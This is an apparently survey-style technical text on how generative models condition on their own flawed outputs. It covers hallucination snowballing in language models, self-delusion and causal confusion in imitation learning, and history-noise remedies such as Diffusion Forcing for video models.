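A model can also give a wrong answer and then make false claims to support it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put three sets of 500 questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, asking whether a number was prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given university, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because it was 13 × 745, but when asked separately whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it correctly said no.

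ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before doing any of the work the question required. When this initial answer was wrong, they went on to justify it. In separate sessions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false justifications as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%, so most of these errors were not due to missing knowledge.

Faithful inference explains the justification well, since texts that open with "No" normally go on to explain why the answer is no. It doesn't explain the wrong opening, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the limited computation a transformer can do before its first word. GPT-4 answered only 17% of the questions correctly, but this is weak evidence about its general ability. Every question of a given type had the same correct answer, so a preference for one opening word could produce a very low score.

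Asking the models to reason step by step before answering reduced the error rate to zero for the senators and to at most 30% for the flights. Current thinking models do this by default, so they have much less trouble with such questions. But about 95% of the older models' remaining wrong answers contained a false claim of the same sort, because an early mistake in the reasoning could have the same effect as a wrong opening word.

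The effect also appears in longer factual texts by newer models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* divides the rate of false claims after a false claim by the rate after a true one. This ratio rises from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 in the one with 8 billion parameters. A mistake therefore makes more difference to the larger model, although it is more accurate in both situations. Its rate of false claims after a true one is 29%, compared with 74% for the smallest model, and the ratios imply rates of about 50% and 80% after a false one.

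Topic could explain some of this, since a model that gets one fact about an obscure person wrong will probably get the next wrong too. The paper reduces this problem by also comparing claims within texts that contain both true and false ones. It then tests the cause directly by using a stronger model to help adjust the original model's word probabilities, only between a false claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. The stronger model's own knowledge may have contributed, although the method keeps the average gap between the two models fixed.

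### Wrong turns in conversation

In conversation, a model may answer before it has all the information. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* divides complete instructions into pieces and has a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. The user might first ask how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then mention that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, and only at the end add that some melt. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the divided one. It fell even though the model often had several attempts, with the conversation ending as soon as one was correct.

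Most of the drop in performance came from inconsistency. A model's best conversations were only slightly worse than its best answers to complete instructions, but the gap between its best and worst attempts grew a lot. The models tended to guess missing details, propose a full solution too early, and keep relying on it after the user supplied facts that contradicted it. The premature guess comes before any error in the history, so self-conditioning can explain only the later reliance on it.

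These models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found that models also rely on wrong answers when no information is missing. They gave geometry problems, with a wrong answer already in the history, to two of the same models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, and to a newer one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier response and 39% when the user suggested it. In smaller models, accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one wrong answer in an earlier turn and by 24% to 62% after five. Faithful inference would produce a gradual decline like this, because each additional mistake is further evidence that the next answer will be wrong.

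### Correcting other people's errors

Many models correct a mistake if a user makes it but leave the same mistake alone in their own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured this by putting identical errors in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the model's own reply begins by giving 3 as the answer, and the model continues from there. He defined the blind spot as

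1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's success rate when the error is its own rather than the user's. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own, the blind spot is 65%. The average over 14 non-thinking models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Thinking models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning they corrected their own errors more often than the user's.

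The models evidently had the knowledge to correct these errors. Tsui traces the difference to the data used to turn a base model into an assistant. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However". The median answer contained none in the usual collections of example answers, but between 30 and 170 in collections written by thinking models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, and training a Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76%.

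The best evidence for faithful inference is that a model's likelihood of correcting a wrong answer depends on the history, even when the model can calculate the right one. In polished example answers, a sentence such as "The answer is 3" normally ends the reply, so a model that imitates them will stop there too. After "Wait", the most likely continuation is a second look at the answer.

The measure overstates how often this matters in practice, because Tsui planted the errors. When he attributed mistakes that models had made on their own to a user, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. In the remaining cases, they may have been unable to produce the right answer.

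It is also unclear how much it matters who made the error. A user's error comes before the model starts its reply, while the model's own error comes partway through it. When Nam and colleagues put both kinds of error in earlier turns, accuracy fell by nearly the same amount for each. The blind spot may therefore have more to do with interrupting an answer than with who made the error.

### Repetition

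Repetition loops are also faithful continuations of a flawed history. Song lyrics, lists and computer logs repeat themselves, so a phrase that has appeared ten times in a row will probably appear again, and a perfect model of such texts would give another repetition a high probability. How long the loop lasts depends on how the sampler chooses tokens. If the model gives a 20% chance of breaking out at each repetition, ordinary sampling ends the loop after five repetitions on average, but always choosing the most probable token never ends it.

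Faithful inference doesn't explain why models start more loops than people do. A perfect model with ordinary sampling would repeat itself as often as its training data does. Arora and colleagues found that GPT-2 repeated itself much more than human writers do, even with ordinary sampling, so the excess must come from errors in the model's predictions.

Newer models can repeat whole answers. Nam and colleagues asked models open-ended questions 50 times each. On one collection of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49 different responses per question, but only 8 when the history already contained the same response five times. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average fell from 42 to 18, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. The repeated responses were not mistakes, which suggests that models generally tend to continue whatever the history contains. Claude also made an exact copy of an unusual but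 valid solution to a programming problem when it was shown one.

An agent performs worse when it keeps repeating an action that has already failed. Sinha and colleagues read through records of failed attempts in three agent benchmarks and estimated that repeated mistakes account for about 20% of failures on general assistant tasks, 33% on online shopping and 48% on simulated household tasks. These estimates are judgements from reading the records, and nobody tested whether the agents would have succeeded with the mistakes removed.

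### Drafts labelled as wrong

If models only predicted text faithfully, telling them that an earlier attempt was wrong should help, because a text that points out a mistake usually goes on to correct it. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu et al., 2026) tested this on 11 thinking models. Each model first solved problems from scratch, then was given the same problems with an incorrect draft solution and told to check the draft before answering.

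The drafts lowered accuracy even though these were thinking models. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on problems from one mathematics competition fell from 52% to 18%. The strongest models were much less affected. GPT-5 lost at most about 6 percentage points on any of the four competitions, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about 4. Each competition contributed only 10 to 21 problems, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

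This seems to conflict with the finding that thinking removes self-conditioning, but the difference between the tasks probably explains it. In the running sum, a thinking model can ignore its earlier answers and recalculate from the list of words. Here the model is instructed to study the draft, which stays in the history while the model works on its own solution.

Even when the draft was explicitly labelled as wrong, the open models that Cheng and colleagues tested did substantially worse on most benchmarks than they had from scratch. Their new solutions also resembled the draft in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24 and each solution can be drawn as a tree. The trees of these solutions were more like the rejected draft's tree than those of the models' from-scratch solutions were. One could defend the lower accuracy as faithful inference,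 since a failed attempt is a sign of a hard problem and the model should expect to fail again, but that would not explain why the new solutions resembled the draft.

The more probable cause is copying. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism makes a model likely to reuse parts of its history, even those it has judged to be wrong. Wu, Kapur and colleagues found that models trained to correct errors often identified a mistake and then repeated it. How well a model avoids this copying seems to depend on its training. Even after correctly rejecting a draft, GPT-OSS-20B did much worse than when it started from scratch, while two OpenReasoning-Nemotron models recovered most of their from-scratch accuracy and sometimes exceeded it.

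## Mistaking past outputs for evidence

Self-delusion is the error of treating one's own output as evidence about a hidden fact that the output did not depend on. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that Maxwell wrote a paper. A person who writes this has usually checked, so the sentence is good evidence that Maxwell wrote it. A language model can write the same sentence as a guess, which is no evidence. Because the words in the history are the same either way, a model trained on human text may continue as if the question were settled. Training on more human text cannot correct the error, because in human text such sentences are good evidence. Unlike self-conditioning, self-delusion does not require a mistake in the history, since a correct guess produces the same unwarranted confidence as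 a wrong one.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, reduce the problem to a choice between two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The training data record which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. They therefore contain only two sequences, "box 1, prize" and "box 2, prize", in equal numbers. Here θ denotes the box that holds the prize, and a denotes the box that someone opens.

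A model that fits these data perfectly gives each box a probability of ½. Suppose it samples box 1. To predict the contents, it conditions on that choice, which by Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) · P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × ½) / ½ = 1

P(prize | a = 1) = 1 × P(θ = 1 | a = 1) + 0 × P(θ = 2 | a = 1) = 1

The model predicts the prize with certainty. That prediction is correct when the expert chose the box, but here the model chose the box at random, so half the time the box will contain a frog.

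The correct calculation uses the do-operator from the mathematics of causation. Writing do(a = 1) means that something sets a to 1 from outside, whatever would normally have determined it. The expert's rule, which tied the choice to the location of the prize, no longer applies. If the model picks box 1 with some probability q that does not depend on θ, then q cancels:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

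P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The contents of the box still count as evidence. If the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, it should conclude that the prize is in box 2. Ortega and colleagues' rule is that a model can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

Applying the rule requires knowing what causes what, and the data do not show this. In a different game, the expert could pick a box first and an assistant could then put the prize in it. Choosing a box would then determine where the prize is, and the model's certainty would be justified. But the recordings would be identical to those of the original game, so no number of them would be enough to tell the two games apart.

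Self-delusion also differs from exposure bias. If the model generates both the choice and the contents of the box, its rollouts match the data exactly, and every one ends with a prize. The error appears only when the real world supplies the contents.

### When failure looks like success

Over many steps, self-delusion can outweigh the evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues simulate a choice among five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 first and wins nothing. If it treats the choice as the expert's, two factors change the odds that machine 3 is the best rather than any particular other one:

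- The choice multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6.
- The missing payout multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = ⅓.

The failed attempt therefore doubles the odds that machine 3 is the best, raising the probability from 20% to 33%. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, only the missing payout counts as evidence, and the probability falls to 8%. In the simulations, conditioning on past choices led the model to a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it treated its choices as interventions, all three runs ended with it mostly choosing the best machine.

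Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested a similar problem in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, with 100 trials of 2,000 steps for each setting. In some settings, the learner that conditioned on its own choices picked an option at random and repeated it indefinitely, so it was right only a fifth of the time. A small change in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could switch it between failure and success. The learner that treated its choices as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Both learners computed their probabilities exactly from the true rules of the game, so a shortage of data cannot explain the difference.

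The problem is milder when experts are less reliable. If the slot-machine expert picked the best machine only 30% of the time and each of the others 17.5%, a choice would multiply the odds by 1.7 instead of 6, so a failed attempt would lower them overall.

Swamy and colleagues also trained neural networks to control simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. The expert knew the target speed, but in one task the learner could see only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Behaviour cloning performed worse when given the last five steps of history, while the interactive method DAgger did not. This fits self-delusion, but a policy that copies its last action would show the same pattern.

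### Training signals that remove the delusion

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is to train on histories in which the model makes the choices. Each step has three parts:

1. The model gives probabilities for the next action and samples one.
2. An expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what they would have done. The log loss on the expert's action trains the model's choices. This is the *counterfactual* signal, because nobody carries out the expert's action.
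3. The environment responds to the model's own action, and the log loss on that response trains the model's predictions. This is the *factual* signal.

In the two-box game, the model opens the wrong box half the time during training, so it minimizes its loss on the contents by predicting the prize with probability ½. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way learns the predictions for do(a).

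The procedure resembles DAgger, but the reason for it is different. DAgger gives guidance to a policy in situations it has not practised, so a policy that already predicts the expert's actions perfectly gains little from it. When the expert has information that the model lacks, however, no number of demonstrations is enough on its own.

Recordings cannot replace the live expert. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model samples box 2, the recording does not continue from the model's choice. A recording that starts with box 2 would not help, because the prize may be in a different place in that game. Ortega and colleagues point out that this problem remains even if the data contain every possible sequence. Solving it requires assumptions about the hidden fact, and their paper leaves open how to build those assumptions into training.

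Correcting only the model's predictions is easier, because the environment can provide the outcomes without an expert. Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings were the same in every game and five were random, but the experts knew them all and always succeeded. The model therefore learned to expect success after its own guesses. Retraining it on its own games, with failures labelled as failures, reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions of success and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18. The retrained model opened the lock in 17.1% of games, compared with 16.3% before, because better predictions did not reveal the five random settings.

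### When no delusion arises

Conditioning and intervening give the same answer if the model has all the relevant information the expert had. In the two-box game, if a label showed where the prize is, the choice would add no information. Observations rich enough to identify the task have nearly the same effect. For example, a language model with the paper's title page in its prompt does not need to infer the author from a sentence it generated earlier. Ortega and colleagues expect the largest errors when the prompt contains little information about the hidden fact and the model cannot gather more.

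To treat its own words as interventions, a language model must also be able to distinguish them from text from other sources. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models trained as assistants do this to some extent. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was less uncertain about the next token when reading its own answers than when reading four other models' answers to the same 20 questions. The base model, which lacked this further training, showed almost no difference. However, the experiment did not test whether a model discounts its own guesses as evidence, and lower uncertainty does not show that it does. It therefore remains unclear how much self-delusion contributes to false statements by current language models.

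### Conditioning on a goal

Some policies learn from recorded behaviour labelled with the total reward, or return, it earned. To use such a policy, the operator supplies a high return as the label, and the model predicts the actions that would accompany it. Ortega and colleagues warn that choosing the label is itself an action. Conditioning on the label makes the model predict as if certain facts about the world were true, even though the operator's choice does not make them true.

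Suppose a safe option always pays 1, while a gamble pays 5 or loses 15 with equal chance. Only the gamble can pay 5, so a model conditioned on a return of 5 always gambles, as if a win were certain, and loses 5 on average. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) uses a similar gambling problem to show that return-conditioned models can fail even with infinite data.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes such failures to a mismatch between the success criterion and the real objective. Gambling is the best way to reach exactly 5, even though it isn't the best way to earn a high average. The paper shows that when the criterion and the objective agree, conditioning on success yields a cautious improvement on the recorded behaviour.

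A card game from Douglas and colleagues shows how cautious this can be. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. If the recorded players choose at random, ⅛ of all games are wins with three diamonds and ¼ are wins that start with a heart. Only a third of the winners started with a diamond, so a model conditioned on winning starts with a diamond a third of the time. After a first diamond, it always plays two more and wins. Overall it wins two thirds of its games, more than the random players' ⅜ but well below the 100% it could achieve by always playing diamonds.

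The model's first move depends on how random players would continue, not on how the model itself would. Retraining it on its own winning games raises the share of games that start with a diamond to ½, and a second round raises it to ⅔. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to the best policy, provided every action has a nonzero probability at the start.

However, a well-chosen goal does not remove self-delusion. Suppose insiders gamble only when they know they will win, which is half the time, and otherwise take the safe option. Every recording ends in a profit, so conditioning on a profit does not change the model's behavior. The model also gambles half the time, but it lacks the insiders' information, so it makes a profit in 75% of cases, whereas always taking the safe option would make a profit every time.

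### Copying the last action

A policy can also confuse cause and effect when it observes everything relevant. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a policy that learns to drive from recorded images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. The policy can predict braking in the recordings from this light and ignore a pedestrian ahead. When the policy drives, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy never brakes.

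The training loss barely penalises a policy for repeating the previous action. If a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes once, for 50 frames, a policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only twice, when braking starts and when it stops. It is 99.8% accurate, yet in use it would never start braking. Relying on a feature that predicts the expert's action without causing it is called *causal confusion*. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies the copycat problem, the common case in which that feature is the previous action.

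*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that one can describe both causal confusion and self-delusion as confounding, in which a hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light. The two differ in practice in whether the hazard is among the model's inputs. In de Haan's example it is, so a better policy is possible with the same inputs.

To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of several simulated control tasks, for instance as a number in the corner of an Atari game. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted unseen expert actions better but scored worse when it played. They also discuss an earlier driving experiment in which access to the car's past positions improved predictions on recorded data but roughly doubled collisions, from 3.4 to 6.5. Collisions varied a lot, but human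 interventions also rose, from 1.3 to 2.9.

Their remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, and then find the right subset by trying the resulting policies in the environment or by asking an expert about situations where the policies disagree. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, and sharing one network avoids training a separate policy for each.

### Robots with long histories

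Robots often need a history, for example to remember which drawers they have searched. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a robot enters a seven-digit password and must remember how many buttons it has pressed. They added a training loss for predicting this number. Prediction accuracy improved on unseen expert recordings, but on the policy's own rollouts it fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had apparently learned to count from incidental features of the expert's movements, which its own movements did not reproduce.

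Mark and colleagues attribute the problem to training data that covers too few long histories. In their method, a separate vision-language model selects a few key frames, such as the moments when the policy presses a button, and the policy receives only those. On real robots, success rates were 70% higher than with the best alternative. This result does not establish the cause, because selecting frames both makes histories more alike and removes misleading features.

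*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) provides stronger evidence for thin coverage. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues trained almost 200 policies with different history lengths, network designs and amounts of data. On two tasks that need little memory, long histories hurt performance when data were limited, but less so as the data grew. In another task, the robot had to push a block to the centre and later return it to its starting side. When data were scarce, policies with long histories often failed to push the block properly, but those that managed it usually chose the correct side, so their difficulty was with pushing rather than memory.

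More data is not always a practical solution because robot data are usually limited, as *Workspace Models* (2026) points out. Agarwal and colleagues also found that a common network design failed badly with long histories while a better one succeeded, which may explain some of the earlier pessimism. They note that nobody has rigorously established how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

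### Over-reliance in video

Zheng, Liu and colleagues propose in *Conditional Residual Prediction* (2026) that video models depend on their history for information they could get elsewhere. They trained a model on 4 million clips, with real frames as its history, to generate five-second videos in chunks of about four frames. A separate network rated the quality of each frame from 0 to 1. When the history came from real clips, average quality was 0.824 in the first chunk and 0.822 in the twentieth. When the history was the model's own output, average quality fell to 0.592 by the twentieth chunk.

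They then distorted the real history and left the chunk that the model was denoising unchanged. Each history frame had a 30% chance of each of five distortions: changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, and two kinds of warping. About 83% of frames therefore had at least one. Average quality fell by 0.089, compared with 0.138 in rollouts.

Their *history over-reliance hypothesis* starts from the two places where the model can find information about the next chunk. Let x be the clean chunk, c its noisy version, y the text prompt and H the history. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing reveals about another, and it splits into two parts:

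I(x; c, H, y) = I(x; c, y) + I(x; H | c, y)

The first term on the right is the information available from the noisy chunk and the prompt alone. The second is the information that only the history can add, such as the direction in which an object was moving. According to the hypothesis, the model also uses the history for information it could get from the noisy chunk and the prompt. This lowers the training loss because real history is clean, but in a rollout it carries the history's errors into the new chunk. The equation does not show which source a network uses, so support for the hypothesis has to come from experiments.

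The remedy runs the same network twice. One run, without the history, makes a complete prediction, and the other, with the history, predicts only a correction:

final prediction = prediction without history + correction with history

If the correct brightness of a pixel is 0.60 and the first run predicts 0.55, the second run learns to add 0.05. Each run has its own loss. Training does not pass the loss on the final prediction back through the run without history, although that loss still adjusts the weights both runs share.

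| Model | Overall video score | Quality lost in rollouts | Quality lost with distorted history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.1 | 0.138 | 0.089 |
| With residual prediction | 77.1 | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| Also compressing each frame separately | 77.5 | 0.039 | None measurable |

The overall score comes from VBench, a standard benchmark. A comparable model that generated the whole clip at once, without a rollout, scored 77.3. About 1.3 points of the improvement in the second row come from predicting clean frames directly, a change that the residual method requires. For the last row, the encoder that compresses frames in groups was replaced, because decoding its output spreads an error in one frame to all later ones.

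The best evidence for over-reliance comes from a version that kept both runs but let the run with history predict the whole chunk instead of a correction. It had a lower training loss on chunks with a history, 0.0790 compared with 0.0818, but its overall score was only 72.6. De Haan and colleagues also found better prediction from real histories but worse performance in use when they studied Pong. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) had already used a related idea for driving, training a separate network to predict the change in action.

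All these videos lasted five seconds, so the experiments do not show whether the remedy prevents drift in longer ones. Ratings of single frames also cannot detect a chunk that looks good but does not follow from the previous one.

### Telling these errors from thin coverage

Self-delusion can occur even after a history that is common in the training data. In the two-box game, half of all recordings begin with "Box 1", but during generation the model makes that choice instead of the expert. One could test for self-delusion by letting the expert choose in some games and a coin in others, without telling the model which, and comparing the model's predictions with the boxes' contents. A deluded model would be right when the expert chose and overconfident when the coin did. More recordings of experts would not fix this error, but showing the model where the prize is would.

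Over-reliance is harder to separate from thin coverage. With enough recordings, a policy can learn whether the brake light or the hazard matters, but only if the two occasionally occur apart. In de Haan's experiments, some policies with the misleading input caught up after many more demonstrations, while others failed completely.

Switching the light on or off in an otherwise unchanged scene would show whether a policy relies on it, because the correct action stays the same. To find out why the policy relies on the light, one could train a copy of it on additional ordinary recordings and another copy on the same number of recordings with the light switched at random. If both copies improve equally, the policy mainly lacked data. If only the second improves, the problem was the correlation between the light and the action in the ordinary recordings.

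Zheng and colleagues' distorted histories test reliance in a similar way, but these histories are unfamiliar to the model, so thin training coverage could explain part of the loss. Repeating the test on models trained with increasing numbers of ordinary clips would help separate this effect from reliance, since a loss due to thin coverage should shrink as the number of clips grows.

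## Training on deliberately corrupted histories

Teacher forcing trains a model to use all the detail in its history, although some of that detail will be wrong during a rollout. A simple remedy is to damage the real histories during training and leave the targets intact. The model then has to predict the correct next frame from an imperfect history, so it learns to repair the damage or rely less on the damaged parts. *The Past Frames the Future* (2026), a survey of memory in video generation, calls these methods history augmentation. They take little compute because they don't require complete rollouts during training.

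### Noise in simulators and games

Learned physics simulators used this method early on. Such a simulator predicts how particles of a liquid or sand will move in the next instant, then uses that prediction as input for the next one. *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (2020) adds small random errors to the particles' past velocities during training and adjusts their positions to match. The errors follow a random walk, so they build up over time steps, as the simulator's own errors do when it runs on its own predictions.

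*Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks* (2020) describes how to change the target as well. Suppose a particle at position 2.0 should move to 2.5. If the noise puts it at 2.1, the target becomes a movement of 0.4 instead of 0.5, so the particle still ends up at 2.5. A model that predicted 0.5 would carry the whole error forward. In the formula e(c) = ε + L · e(c − 1), this training lowers L, the factor that multiplies earlier errors. To choose the amount of noise, the researchers measured the model's error over a single step and tried noise levels above and below it. They trained their simulators only on single steps but ran them for hundreds. *Differentiable Graph Neural Network Simulator for the Back-Analysis of Post-Liquefaction Residual Strength* (2026) still uses the 2020 method to simulate flowing soil.

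*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) applied noise to video. GameNGen, the paper's system, simulates the shooting game DOOM while someone plays it. A diffusion model generates each frame from the last 64 frames and the last 64 actions, which cover a little over three seconds. The model trained on recordings of an automatic player, with real frames as the history.

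For each training example, the researchers drew a noise level between 0 and 0.7 and added that much noise to the history frames. They also gave the network the noise level, sorted into one of ten ranges. The network can then make full use of a clean history and rely less on a noisy one, without having to estimate the noise level from the frames.

To measure the effect of adding noise, the GameNGen researchers trained a second model without it and had both models generate 64 frames from each of 512 starting points. Without noise, quality fell quickly after 10 to 20 frames, and adding noise prevented this. The scores compare each frame with the original recording, so they also penalise a good-looking rollout in which the player moves slightly too fast, but this applies to both models and cannot explain the gap between them. In a separate test, human raters compared three-second clips from GameNGen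 with clips from the real game. When the GameNGen clips were taken after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous generation, raters identified the real game 50% of the time, no better than guessing, though the researchers could often tell the two apart within seconds.

The method helped even without added noise during generation. The ten noise ranges may be part of the reason. If they are equally wide, the lowest covers noise levels from 0 to 0.07, so the network also trained on slightly noisy frames that had the same label as clean ones.

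Adding noise to past frames does not fix every fault in how a model uses its history. If a player keeps shooting at nothing, GameNGen may make an enemy appear, because the automatic player in its training recordings usually shot when enemies were present. Corrupting the frames does not remove this correlation. The error resembles self-delusion, except that the misleading action comes from the player instead of the model.

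### Diffusion Forcing

GameNGen handles noise in the history separately from the noise it removes to generate a new frame. Diffusion Forcing, which Chen and colleagues had introduced a month earlier, treats both in the same way. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a real clip and draw an independent noise level for each frame, anywhere from clean to pure noise.
2. Add the corresponding amount of noise to each frame.
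3. Go through the clip from start to finish. At each frame, the network receives the noisy frame, its noise level and a summary of the noisy frames before it, and predicts the noise in the current frame.
4. Add up the squared errors over all frames and adjust the network to reduce them.

The loss is therefore

loss = average of Σₜ ‖ εₜ − ε̂(x̃ₜ, kₜ, sₜ₋₁) ‖²

- x̃ₜ is frame t after the noising, and kₜ is its noise level.
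- εₜ is the noise in that frame, and ε̂ is the network's prediction of it.
- sₜ₋₁ is the summary of the earlier noisy frames.

Chen and colleagues describe noise as partial masking. A frame at level 0 is fully visible, a frame at level 1 is completely hidden, and a frame in between is partly hidden. Older training methods then correspond to particular patterns of noise levels. For a clip of three frames, typical patterns are:

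| Training method | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, predicting frame 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Full-sequence diffusion | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

They prove that their loss optimises a reweighted lower bound on the likelihood of the noisy sequences, and that a sufficiently flexible network can do this for all patterns of noise levels at once. In some of these patterns every frame is either clean or pure noise, so a single network can learn to predict a frame from any selection of earlier frames.

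During a rollout, the sampler denoises each frame completely, then presents it to the network as slightly noisy when generating the next. It can do this by giving the finished frame a low but nonzero noise label, but the frame then contains slightly less noise than its label indicates. The paper's video model avoids this mismatch by reusing the summary it computed when the frame was almost clean. A transformer could instead add a little fresh noise to the frame.

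This is why rollouts can run longer than the training clips. The network has trained on slightly noisy histories with the true next frame as the target, so it tends to correct small errors instead of adding to them. If it corrects errors as fast as new ones appear, the history at the thousandth frame is no further from the training data than the history at the tenth.

Chen and colleagues tested this on videos of the game Minecraft and of walks through simulated mazes. Their model stayed stable for about 1,000 frames, far beyond its training length. Two models with the same architecture, one using teacher forcing and the other full-sequence diffusion, soon broke down. The researchers judged this from sample videos. The comparison does not separate the effect of training with noise from the effect of labelling finished frames as noisy.

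The researchers also tested damage the model had not seen in training. A robot arm had to swap an apple and an orange using a third position, so it had to remember where the fruits had started. It succeeded 80% of the time. When the researchers added visual distractions or blocked the camera, and labelled those images as noisy, the success rate fell only to 76%. A model trained on clean histories succeeded 48% of the time. So the noise label also helps with other kinds of damage, but only if someone knows which images are unreliable.

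### The Diffusion Forcing Transformer

Song and colleagues adapted the method to transformers that process all the frames of a clip together. Each prediction can then also use noisy versions of later frames. The loss is

loss = average of ‖ ε − ε̂(x̃₁, …, x̃_T, k₁, …, k_T) ‖²

where ε is the noise in all T frames. During generation, the history frames have noise level 0, and there can be any number of them. The sampler can also hide them completely with pure noise, which gives the unconditional score that history guidance needs.

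A more obvious way to train for different histories is frame dropout, which hides some history frames completely and leaves the others clean. Song and colleagues suggest that dropout does worse because it uses the training frames inefficiently. If 12 of 16 frames serve as history, the network processes all 16 but only four count in the loss, whereas all 16 count in the Diffusion Forcing Transformer. Dropout also provides no partly damaged frames, so the network is not trained to repair them.

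They compared the methods on Kinetics-600, a standard collection of short clips of human actions, using the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). To calculate it, a pretrained network converts each real and each generated clip into a list of features. FVD then compares the two sets of clips by the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their features:

FVD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With a single feature, this distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real clips have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated clips have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the distance is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Lower is better, so a model that generates good clips with too little variety also gets a worse score, because its standard deviation is too small.

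| Training method, same architecture | FVD |
|---|---|
| Diffusion Forcing Transformer, trained from scratch | 4.3 |
| Diffusion Forcing Transformer, fine-tuned from a full-sequence model | 4.7 |
| Standard diffusion | 4.8 |
| Frame dropout | 6.4 |

The new method's flexibility did not reduce its quality, even compared with a standard model trained specifically for the history length in the test. Fine-tuning took only 12.5% of the compute used for the original training, so developers can convert existing models.

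These clips are short and start from real frames, so they are weak evidence about drift. Song and colleagues also generated 64-frame videos in a rollout on the same data. Without guidance, the Diffusion Forcing Transformer scored 208.0 and standard diffusion scored 247.5. The Diffusion Forcing Transformer did better, as expected, but both scores are far worse than on short clips. *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (2026) reports that drift also remains a problem in newer models trained with Diffusion Forcing.

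### Stability against detail

Noise hides errors in the history, but it hides correct information too. Take a pixel that never changes within a clip, while its value varies between clips with mean 0 and variance 1. If the history is a single frame with added noise of standard deviation 0.5, the best prediction of the pixel is

(value in the history) / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8 × (value in the history)

An error of 0.1 in the history therefore shrinks to 0.08 in the next frame and to about 0.01 after ten frames. But the pixel's true value fades at the same rate, and a sampler replaces what is lost with a plausible but unrelated value. With a clean history, the best prediction is an exact copy, which preserves both the true value and the error. A longer history preserves more detail because independent noise averages out across frames. With 16 noisy frames, the factor rises from 0.8 to 0.98, but the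 next frame then also keeps 98% of any error common to all 16.

Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HiAR*, express the same trade-off for video models. If the noise has weight σ, the network receives

history = (1 − σ) · true frame + (1 − σ) · error + σ · noise

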